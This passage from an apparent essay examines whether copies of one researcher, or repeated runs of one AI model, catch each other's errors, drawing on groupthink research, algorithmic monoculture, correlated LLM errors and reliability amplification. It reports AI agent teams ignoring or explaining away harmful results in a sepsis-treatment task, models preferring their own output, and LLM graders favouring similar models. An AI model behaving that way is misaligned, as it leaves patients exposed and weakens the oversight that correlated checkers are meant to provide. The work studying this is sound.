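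In this toy model, adding copies of a person makes up for weak skills but not for missing ones. If each copy's attempt succeeds or fails independently, unlimited copies of a person with two half-strength skills will always succeed when a problem needs one of those skills. Those are two of the 20 skills, so the copies make progress on 10 percent of the hardest problems, which is no more than two people with different skills manage. On the easiest problems, the copies succeed every time.

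### When nobody speaks up

Variety is useful only if people speak up. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups of able people sometimes make terrible decisions because they care more about agreeing than checking the plan, which he called groupthink. His best-known case was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles with American backing landed in Cuba and surrendered within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had let the plan go ahead. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had objected in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for keeping so quiet.

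Janis saw the same pattern in the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with the planning of the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, which he thought groups had done well. He believed the main cause was cohesion, meaning how much members valued belonging to the group. He thought the problem was made worse by isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed a favoured option, members with similar backgrounds, and stress.

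Cases like these are weak evidence, because Janis knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for symptoms. Experiments have supported only parts of the theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a management problem and told some leaders to encourage discussion and others to push their own view. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesion made no clear difference. James Esser's 1998 review also found little consistent support for cohesion as a cause, and better support for the effect of a directive leader. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reviewed the same 25 years of research that year and noted that studies had rarely found the full set of symptoms Janis described. In their own experiments, cohesion harmed decisions mainly when the group also felt its image was threatened.

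Groupthink and copying can look the same from outside because everyone seems to agree, but in groupthink some people keep quiet about their doubts, whereas copies may not have any. Suppose ten officials are deciding whether to release an AI model, and three of them privately think it's unsafe but don't want to contradict the director. Those three would object in a secret ballot. If the officials were instead ten copies of Rosa, and Rosa saw nothing wrong with the model, nobody would object even in secret.

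Most of the usual cures, like that ballot, help people say what they already think. Janis advised leaders to keep their own views to themselves at first and to have separate subgroups work on the same question. Copies who took these steps would mostly give the same answer again, and the project might become more confident because it had invited dissent and heard none. Janis also recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge the group. That could work for copies too, provided that Rosa doesn't choose only experts who think as she does. He suggested asking a member to play devil's advocate, but a copy in that role would have to invent objections she doesn't hold.

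Copies may still suffer from ordinary groupthink on long projects, after their experiences have made them different. A copy who has spent a month on an unusual idea might find that 900 others think it's a mistake. She has a better excuse for keeping quiet than Schlesinger had, because she knows the others reason as she does, so the most likely explanation for the disagreement may be that she made an error. If so, she is right to defer. But if she has seen evidence that the others haven't, they need to hear it, and a secret ballot or a leader who listens could help.

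## What do shared algorithms and copied AI models show?

Repeated runs of one AI model make mostly the same mistakes, and models from different companies share many mistakes too. Polling several runs or models therefore helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Research on shared algorithms also shows that two decision-makers who rely on the same ranking can both do worse than if each had used a separate, less accurate one.

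### Two firms and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

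Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, one excellent and two mediocre. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise. A shared algorithm puts that candidate first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise. If both firms use their own rankings, and their errors are independent, one of them hires the excellent candidate 84 percent of the time, because the second firm often picks that candidate when the first has not. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 80 percent, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its own chance of hiring the excellent candidate drops from 42 to 40 percent.

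Neither firm would give up the algorithm, though. These are one firm's chances of hiring the excellent candidate:

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks for itself | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and both end up worse off than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

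They prove that such an algorithm exists, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4 percent less in total than if both firms had ranked the candidates themselves. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm is worth sharing, and in the example above any algorithm over 84 percent would be good enough. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper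 limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### From hiring people to choosing projects

By analogy, suppose two research teams are each choosing a project, and copies of Rosa lead both. The copies work down the same ranked list, so if Rosa has put the best project at the bottom, neither team takes it, although a less able colleague might have. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the point beyond algorithms to any decision-makers whose evaluations are highly correlated and who therefore miss "hidden gems".

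The analogy is loose, because two teams can work on the same project but two firms can't hire the same person. The manager's problem is also easier, because the firms are competing, while a manager in charge of both teams cares only about their combined results. If one firm in the example uses the algorithm and the other ranks candidates itself, one of them hires the excellent candidate 92 percent of the time, which is more often than when both firms use the same method. Competing firms wouldn't stay in that arrangement, because the firm doing its own ranking could gain by switching to the algorithm. A manager could let Rosa choose one project and a colleague choose the other.

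Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider a committee with two jobs to fill. It can hire the top two people on its list, or hire the first and rank the rest afresh the next day. If their first condition holds, ranking afresh is better. A second copy of Rosa could also rank the candidates afresh, but this would help less than it does in the model, where all the error in a ranking is random noise, because the copy would repeat most of Rosa's errors.

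Sharing an algorithm can also lead to the same people getting bad outcomes from every decision-maker, which Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person*. If four lenders each reject a fifth of applicants independently, about 1 applicant in 600 is rejected by all four. If the lenders share an algorithm, all four reject the same fifth. In tests on standard data sets for studying fairness, systems that shared training data produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt), and depended on how developers had adapted it.

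A scientist whose proposal is rejected can normally try another funder. If copies of Rosa reviewed every proposal, the scientist would usually get the same answer again, and an idea that Rosa undervalues might never be funded.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

Models from different companies can also make the same errors, even though they aren't copies of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the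 second, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

Pairs from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more on the larger leaderboard, as did pairs with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 percent of the questions they both miss.

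One possible reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may tend to pick these. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, and harder questions made the models only slightly more alike, so question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation. The trend was also stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the cause remains unclear.

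Some shared errors come from shared conventions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models gave the same wrong answer, and judged four of these to be genuine shared errors. In one, every model set up a problem about an accelerating object the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of the reference answer of 3,536. In another, all four models identified the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Human scientists who learned from the same textbook could easily share errors like these too.

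Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with only 0.3 percent if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job.

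In a second simulation, firms could each hire one person, and the researchers compared the hires with human ratings. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Among the arrangements that used language models, they did best when each used a different company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. This result supports using Rosa if she is much better than her colleagues, although the simulation didn't compare the best single model with a mixture, which would have been closer to the choice a project faces.

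### Judges that resemble what they judge

Companies often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues studied whether graders favour models that make similar mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on two-option questions will agree 82 percent of the time even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore used a measure of this form:

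similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed 91 percent of the time, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong option each model picks and how much probability it gives each option.

Nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The graded models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers a rough measure of each one's accuracy. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model's 67 percent correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on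 the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 percent.

Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as right when another model gives it. Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a shared writing style. Both explanations would apply strongly to copies of Rosa grading one another, since they would share her beliefs and her taste in arguments.

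### Thirty runs of one model

In the tests closest to copying a person, researchers ask one model the same question many times. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

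Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the answers to each question had scattered around the truth instead of around the model's own mistaken average. Much as in the airport example, all runs of a model shared its average error on a question, and the rest of their error was almost uncorrelated between runs. The shared error was so large that, across questions, two runs of the same model had an error correlation of 0.906. This is very close to the 0.9 invented for Rosa, and it makes thirty runs worth about 1.1 independent judges.

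In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model bet against each other on questions about common misconceptions. The copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, whether 5 or 40 took part. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

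Li and Hai tested 28 models on checking facts, mathematical solutions and computer code, and on telling true answers from plausible falsehoods. A majority vote among three runs of one model was hardly better than a single run. The three studies give these correlations:

| Study | Task | Runs of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
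| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Li and Hai | Accepting or rejecting answers | 1.00 | about 0.6 |

Li and Hai's figures are correlations between the hidden scores in their model of voting, and these are usually stronger than correlations between the votes. The rows are therefore not directly comparable, but in each row, runs of the same AI model are clearly more alike than different AI models are.

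Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, like colleagues who share an education. The right-hand column is therefore a better guide to a team of different researchers than to copies of one. Copies of Rosa would share her memories, temperament and half-formed hunches as well as her education, so the column for runs of one model is the closer comparison. Even that column may understate how much the copies share, because a model may have picked up a wider range of methods than Rosa has.

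Two people's errors need not correlate at 0.4 or 0.6 just because two models' errors do. Most of the models in these three studies were fairly small, and they answered short questions with known answers, which gave their runs no chance to diverge. In the guessing studies, one person's repeated answers correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.8, which is lower than Fortuna and Bertalanič found for models.

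Some of that difference comes from settings that engineers can change. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature (the randomness setting) from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation dropped from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71 to 69 percent. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62 percent. As with a tired Rosa, the lower correlation partly reflected worse answers. Telling one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, also lowered the correlation.

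But training can make errors more correlated. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. This training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one, and both became more accurate. Developers who built an imitation of Rosa from a language model might use similar training to make it more helpful. If so, its copies could vary less than Rosa herself would from one day to the next.

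### Three forecasters that were nearly one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula for the effective number of judges gives 1.2.

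However, the way Spiro measured error exaggerates how alike the models were. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who gave 50 percent to everything would have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even if neither was biased. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict. Spiro contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, but those come from other questions. The professional forecasters of US growth discussed earlier had a correlation of about 0.8.

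Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' errors. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 of the questions were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear effect of the models. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the errors hadn't spread. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and people who trust AI more might copy it more.

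The models may have picked up their errors from people. Before ChatGPT, human overestimates already varied across five subject areas in much the same way as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. Both people and models were especially likely to overestimate the chance of technological events. Five subject areas are too few to settle the matter, but if Spiro is right, checking Rosa's work with an AI model might miss some of the mistakes that most people make.

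### When a vote loses to its best member

Because models share so many errors, a majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best model 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

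Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best. But the average model was right only about 75 percent of the time, and the vote did better than 11 of the 15, so voting would be a good choice for someone who didn't know which models were better. A project that has picked Rosa carefully is closer to knowing which is best, as long as its vetting identified the best researcher for the questions it will face.

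Some of the shared failures came from flawed questions. A few questions were about a document that the models didn't have, and one gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". Flawed questions can lead any study that counts shared errors to overstate them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, though, removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answer keys made little difference.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time, and no two are correlated. They are never all wrong if the number who are wrong is always zero or two, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always one or three.

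Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. That is 5.2 percent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get right the questions that every model fails. A project using copies would likewise need to measure how often they all fail on the same problem, because a low average correlation wouldn't rule out a serious shared weakness.

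A committee could require six approvals out of seven, rather than a simple majority, before releasing a model if a bad release would be much worse than a delay. Across the committees that Li and Hai tested, setting the number of approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be reduced losses by about 13 percent. Also accounting for correlated errors reduced them by roughly another 3 points. But if the members nearly always agree, every such rule gives almost the same result as asking one of them. Requiring six copies of Rosa to approve would protect the project from her occasional slips but not from mistakes she makes consistently.

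When a panel mixes copies with other people, the copies can also outvote everyone else while adding little information. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, and five were versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. Error correlations averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and the panel was worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right and the vote was wrong. Counting dependent evidence several times can distort safety assessments in the same way.

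One fix is to have each family agree on an answer and then give each family one vote, weighted by its accuracy. On one test, this barely changed the panel's overall accuracy. It corrected the panel's answer on about a quarter of the questions where the vote had overruled the best model, but those were only 2.5 percent of all questions. It also made the panel slightly worse on easier questions, because weak families had more influence than before.

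Giving the more accurate families even more weight raised the score on that test by about half a point. It lowered the score by 0.6 points on another test, which involved reading text in images, because it reduced the influence of the largest family, which was particularly good at reading. The best method used records of earlier answers to learn when to trust each combination of models, and it raised scores on all three tests by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

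If forty copies of Rosa sat on a panel with five other researchers, the copies would win every vote they agreed on. Giving the copies one shared vote would prevent that, but it would give Rosa too little weight on subjects where her judgement is better than the other five's. To set her weight sensibly, the project would need to know how often she and each of the others had been right on similar questions, and how often they had been wrong on the same ones.

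## Can copies of one person catch each other's mistakes?

Copies can catch slips, mistakes Rosa would notice if she reread her own work on a better day. They will usually approve mistakes that follow from what she believes. She knows enough to see many other mistakes but doesn't look for them. Whether copies catch those depends on how the project organises the checking.

Suppose a copy of Rosa writes a safety report on a new AI model. She takes one figure from the wrong row of a table, and she assumes that planted flaws are a fair test of whether the model finds real ones. Three other copies check the report. If each has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the misread figure, and these lapses are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is less than 3 percent. None of them will object to the planted flaws, because each would have used the same test. The report also leaves out how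 the model does on long files. The checkers know this matters and would see the gap at once if asked about it, but the report reads smoothly and nothing in it reminds them to look.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way for copies to correct one another's occasional failures. He wanted it because dividing work among copies multiplies the chances for something to go wrong. He was thinking mainly of failures of motive. He imagined that one day in a million he might feel a destructive urge, and hoped that a group of his copies would give in to such an urge only once in a billion days.

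In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal she finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, two or more fail together about 0.03 percent of the time. Exactly one fails about 3 percent of the time, so those cases matter most. If the group picked a proposal at random in those cases, the bad one would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1 percent. If the two sound copies always recognised the bad proposal, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03 percent. If they let it through one time in ten, the rate would be about 0.3 percent.

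Engineers protect calculations from errors by running them three times and taking the majority answer. This works because a calculation has one right answer, but a research decision may have many good ones. Christiano gave the example of copies who choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent. Because copies of Rosa are alike, they would probably find it easier than strangers to settle on a plan they all like.

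Long projects are harder because only the copy who thought of a plan knows all of it. Once the group adopts one copy's plan, it depends on that copy, unless all three first work out a version that any of them could continue. Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent thinking. A failing copy who was much cleverer than the others could persuade them to agree, although copies from one saved state would start out equally clever.

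The scheme assumes that each copy has only a small chance of failing on any given question. On questions where Rosa usually fails, the vote makes things worse, as it did on her blind-spot problems earlier. Christiano accepted that the same misleading argument may fool all ten copies. He felt fairly safe trusting a careful person with 100 million randomly chosen questions, but not with 10³⁰. To address this, he proposed a second procedure, security amplification, in which copies break a question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. Working on such small pieces makes the copies somewhat less capable, just as a translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it less well.

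Breaking a question into simpler pieces helps when something in the question causes the error, such as a seductive argument. It doesn't help when the error comes from an idea Rosa lacks, because Rosa chooses the pieces and none of them will contain that idea.

### Answers that reinforce themselves

Passing messages between copies creates another problem, which some critics of HCH describe in terms of attractors. An attractor here is a set of messages where reading one tends to make a person write another from the set. If gloomy reports lead Rosa to write gloomy reports, gloom can spread through the whole tree. A copy who receives a slightly more cheerful report still writes a gloomy one, so small disturbances don't break the pattern. The most likely attractors are therefore probably exaggerated versions of ordinary human habits. A weird string of text that hypnotised its reader into repeating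 it would be much more fragile, because one copying mistake could stop it from working.

Suppose the evidence at the bottom of the tree implies a 40 percent chance that a model is hiding some of its abilities, but Rosa's instinct is 10 percent. Each copy who passes the estimate up moves it a fifth of the way towards 10. After three levels the estimate is 25 percent, and after ten it is 13 percent. By then the copies have counted Rosa's instinct ten times, but each adjustment would look like sensible caution to the next copy.

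If Rosa was in an unproductive frame of mind when she was scanned, every new copy also starts in it and interprets the reports from below accordingly. She may know this and ask her copies for arguments that would change her mind. But they will send her the arguments they find most persuasive, which may not be the soundest. The danger seems greatest for philosophical questions, because experiments can't settle them and few people change their outlook on them in the two weeks a copy might get.

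Nobody has run a deep tree of copies, so all of this is speculation. Good habits might also reinforce themselves, if careful answers prompt other careful answers. In a shallow tree, a pattern has fewer levels over which to build up, and copies would prevent the drift from 40 to 13 by passing on the original evidence with their conclusions.

Some defenders of HCH suggest putting 90 or even 99 percent of the copies to work on supervision, incentives and training in good reasoning, a share no human organisation could spare. Sceptics reply that the copies would have to design all this themselves, and that designing it may be as hard as solving the alignment problem. The extra supervisors would certainly catch more slips, but they would be looking for the kinds of bad reasoning that Rosa already knows about.

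### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

The best evidence that people can check themselves comes from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016). In the study, 237 people answered five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and explained their choices. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the explanation was really their own. To disguise this, the researchers told them that they had originally chosen a different answer.

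Just under half of the participants didn't notice that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. They rejected it 56 percent of the time, and they were better at rejecting bad arguments than good ones, turning down 66 percent of arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of arguments for right ones. In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer and then had to justify it. Few changed their answer while writing the justification, and people who were wrong did so about as rarely as people who were right. When the same arguments were later presented as a stranger's, the people who didn't recognize their own rejected 69 percent of the bad ones and 43 percent of the good ones.

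This is encouraging for copies. A new copy of Rosa doesn't remember writing the first copy's argument, so she can read it as she would read someone else's, and the project doesn't have to deceive her.

However, the false reminder also showed people the right answer before they judged any arguments, because the researchers told those who had chosen a wrong answer that they had chosen the right one. In the first experiment, the share of unsuspecting participants with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent. It would have risen to 59 percent if they had all ignored the arguments and kept the answer the researchers attributed to them. They also rejected more bad arguments than good ones, which is better evidence of good judgement, but this is still a weak filter, since 54 percent of the arguments they accepted were for right answers.

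Trouche and colleagues also stress that people examine an argument carefully mainly when they disagree with its conclusion. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, whoever wrote them. A copy of Rosa will usually agree with another copy's conclusion, so she will usually read the argument for it less carefully.

Hiding who wrote a report probably wouldn't change this much. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their judgments. Giving the checker a reason to doubt the conclusion looks more promising. A project could have some copies make the best case for the opposite conclusion before they see the report, or show them the evidence and ask what follows from it.

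Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The analysis left out everyone who noticed the trick, and those people tended to be the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those who had answered correctly noticed it, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered incorrectly. Some of the rest may have been paying little attention to the problems or their own answers. If so, they were catching careless mistakes that a second copy of Rosa would also catch, and the experiment has little bearing on opinions she has held for years.

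### Assuming the first answer was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig developed a way for people to check their own numerical estimates, sometimes called "considering the opposite". A person assumes that her first estimate was wrong, thinks of reasons why, works out whether those reasons suggest it was too high or too low, and then estimates again. Herzog and Hertwig reported that averaging a person's two estimates helped more when she used this method.

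Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that one part of this advice can backfire. In nine studies with 8,465 participants, they asked some people to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. In each of the first five studies, answering that question made the average of the two guesses less likely to beat the first guess, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. In a laboratory study, where students estimated quantities such as the share of people who prefer politics to sports, the average beat the first guess 49 percent of the time when students answered the question, compared with 55 percent when they didn't.

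People who answered the question were more likely to move their guess further in the direction it already leaned. Someone who had guessed 42 percent, for example, became more likely to say 35 than 50. This usually made the guess worse, because about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme, but it helped when the right answer was extreme. Herzog and Hertwig's participants thought of reasons first and never had to commit to a direction, so the finding doesn't refute their method. But it suggests that a copy who has to say which way another copy went wrong may push the answer further in the direction Rosa already leans.

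Answering the question also made the two guesses more alike in all five studies. In the laboratory study, their correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.72.

A project can avoid some of this by asking the second copy for an estimate before she sees the first copy's. That makes her random error more independent but doesn't change Rosa's bias. If the trip to the airport takes 60 minutes and one copy guesses 50, a fresh copy is as likely to guess 40 as 50. The average of the two is then 45 or 50, which is no closer to 60 than the first guess.

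### Different instructions for the same model

A project could tell each copy to approach the problem differently, instead of asking copies to doubt themselves. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which an AI system has five hours to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The system ran one model eight times on each problem and took a weighted vote. Normally all eight runs had the same instructions, but in the experiments some had to start with small cases, others had to work backwards from the constraints, and others had to identify the type of problem and apply a standard technique.

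With identical instructions, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems per attempt over 21 attempts at the competition. With three different mixtures of instructions, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes the results worse, but each mixture had only one attempt, and scores with identical instructions had a standard deviation of 1.7. The results do make a large benefit from variety unlikely. Each of the three alternative approaches did slightly worse than the usual instructions when all eight runs used it, so any benefit from mixing them had to make up for a loss of accuracy.

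Nitarach explains the failure by arguing that the runs' errors were already uncorrelated, which would leave nothing for variety to improve, but the calculation behind this claim can't support it. It estimates the correlation separately for each problem, using that problem's own success rate as the baseline. For N runs, this gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the runs answered. The study reports the results for eight runs (−0.143) and three runs (−0.5) as though they were measurements. The calculation also leaves out problems that every run got wrong, where a shared blind spot would show up.

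The competition's organisers reported that the same model, given 20 tries at each of the 50 problems, found the right answer at least once on about 45 or 46 of them. With 100 tries, it did so on about 49. Nitarach's best vote got 42, so on several problems the model could find the right answer but wrong answers won the vote. For problems like these, a project gains more from a better way to recognise right answers than from more varied instructions.

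A model may not be the right judge of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the group's standard for employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Goel and colleagues' graders similarly gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Copies of Rosa probably wouldn't overrate their own work on purpose, but they would find each other's reasoning natural and easy to follow, and could easily mistake that for quality.

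### When checking is nobody's job

Copies can also miss a mistake that any one of them would have caught alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce cost.

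In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmers did one part each. With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's programs. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the gaps were 36 and 35 points. Two less capable models had gaps of 1 and 5 points, but capability didn't predict the gap in general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

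Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as outside their assignment.

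The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to put one programmer in charge of meeting those requirements, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. Similarly, one copy of Rosa could be made responsible for the whole report, and that copy might well catch the missing section on long files. But because the copy in charge would still be Rosa, the team would be no better than Rosa at noticing problems.

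People leave problems to one another, so copies of a person could easily do the same. Rosa might assume that someone as conscientious as she is had already checked. Or she might realise that if she doesn't check, the other copies probably aren't checking either, for the same reason. A project could test her in advance to find out which she would do.

### Letting copies grow apart

If copies fail to correct each other because they are too alike, a project could make them less alike. It could train one copy in statistics and another in security engineering, give them different reading, and let them work apart for years. At a thousand times human speed, ten years of work would take less than four days, although any experiments they needed would still run at normal speed.

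Separate careers could help a good deal. In the airport example, every copy shares 15 minutes of error, of which 5 are common bias and 10 are Rosa's personal bias. Suppose that separate careers cut her personal bias to 5 minutes and give each copy new habits, which add independent errors with a variance of 75. The shared error falls to 10 minutes, so the expected squared error for n copies is 100 + (75 + 25)/n. For ten copies that is 110, compared with 227.5 for ten identical copies and 37.5 for ten strangers. If the careers cut the personal bias only to 9 minutes, the shared error would be 14 minutes and the expected squared error would stay above 196 however many copies took part.

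Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Training can supply skills that Rosa lacks, but extra copies can't. Her taste in problems may be much harder to change, if early influences last as long as scientists' citation habits suggest. Every copy would also start with those influences, because a single scan can't provide a younger Rosa from before she had them.

If the copies chose their own reading during those years, they would pick what interests Rosa and might all end up with similar lists, so someone else should probably choose it. Each copy also needs teachers or results that can show her she is wrong, since ten years spent only with other Rosas would reinforce the opinions she already has. The copies could work separately until their views had settled, and only then compare answers.

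The original vetting would cover these copies less and less over time. Examiners tested the saved state, so their findings should apply well to a copy who has worked for a week, but a copy with ten more years of experience is in some ways a different person. Shulman's proposal to end each copy after a limited time was meant to prevent this kind of change, so a project that wants its copies to change can't follow it. The researcher's honesty might last better than her opinions, but no one has ever spent ten years as one of many copies, so ordinary experience of how people age is a poor guide.

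The project could examine each copy again at the end of her training, save her new state and make further copies from that. Five versions of Rosa would need five more examinations, though the examiners could look just for changes from the original. If one version had developed a flaw during her training, the others might outvote her, as Christiano hoped that sound copies would outvote a failing one. But a flaw that the first examination missed would probably be present in all five.

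## Would emulating several different people solve the problem?

Emulating several people would remove much of the error peculiar to Rosa but wouldn't solve the problem, because people who work separately still make many of the same mistakes. If one AI model imitates them all, it can also add its own mistakes to every imitation. Still, experience with safety-critical software suggests that using different people can help a great deal, especially if the project investigates disagreements instead of settling them by vote.

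### A forum of imitations

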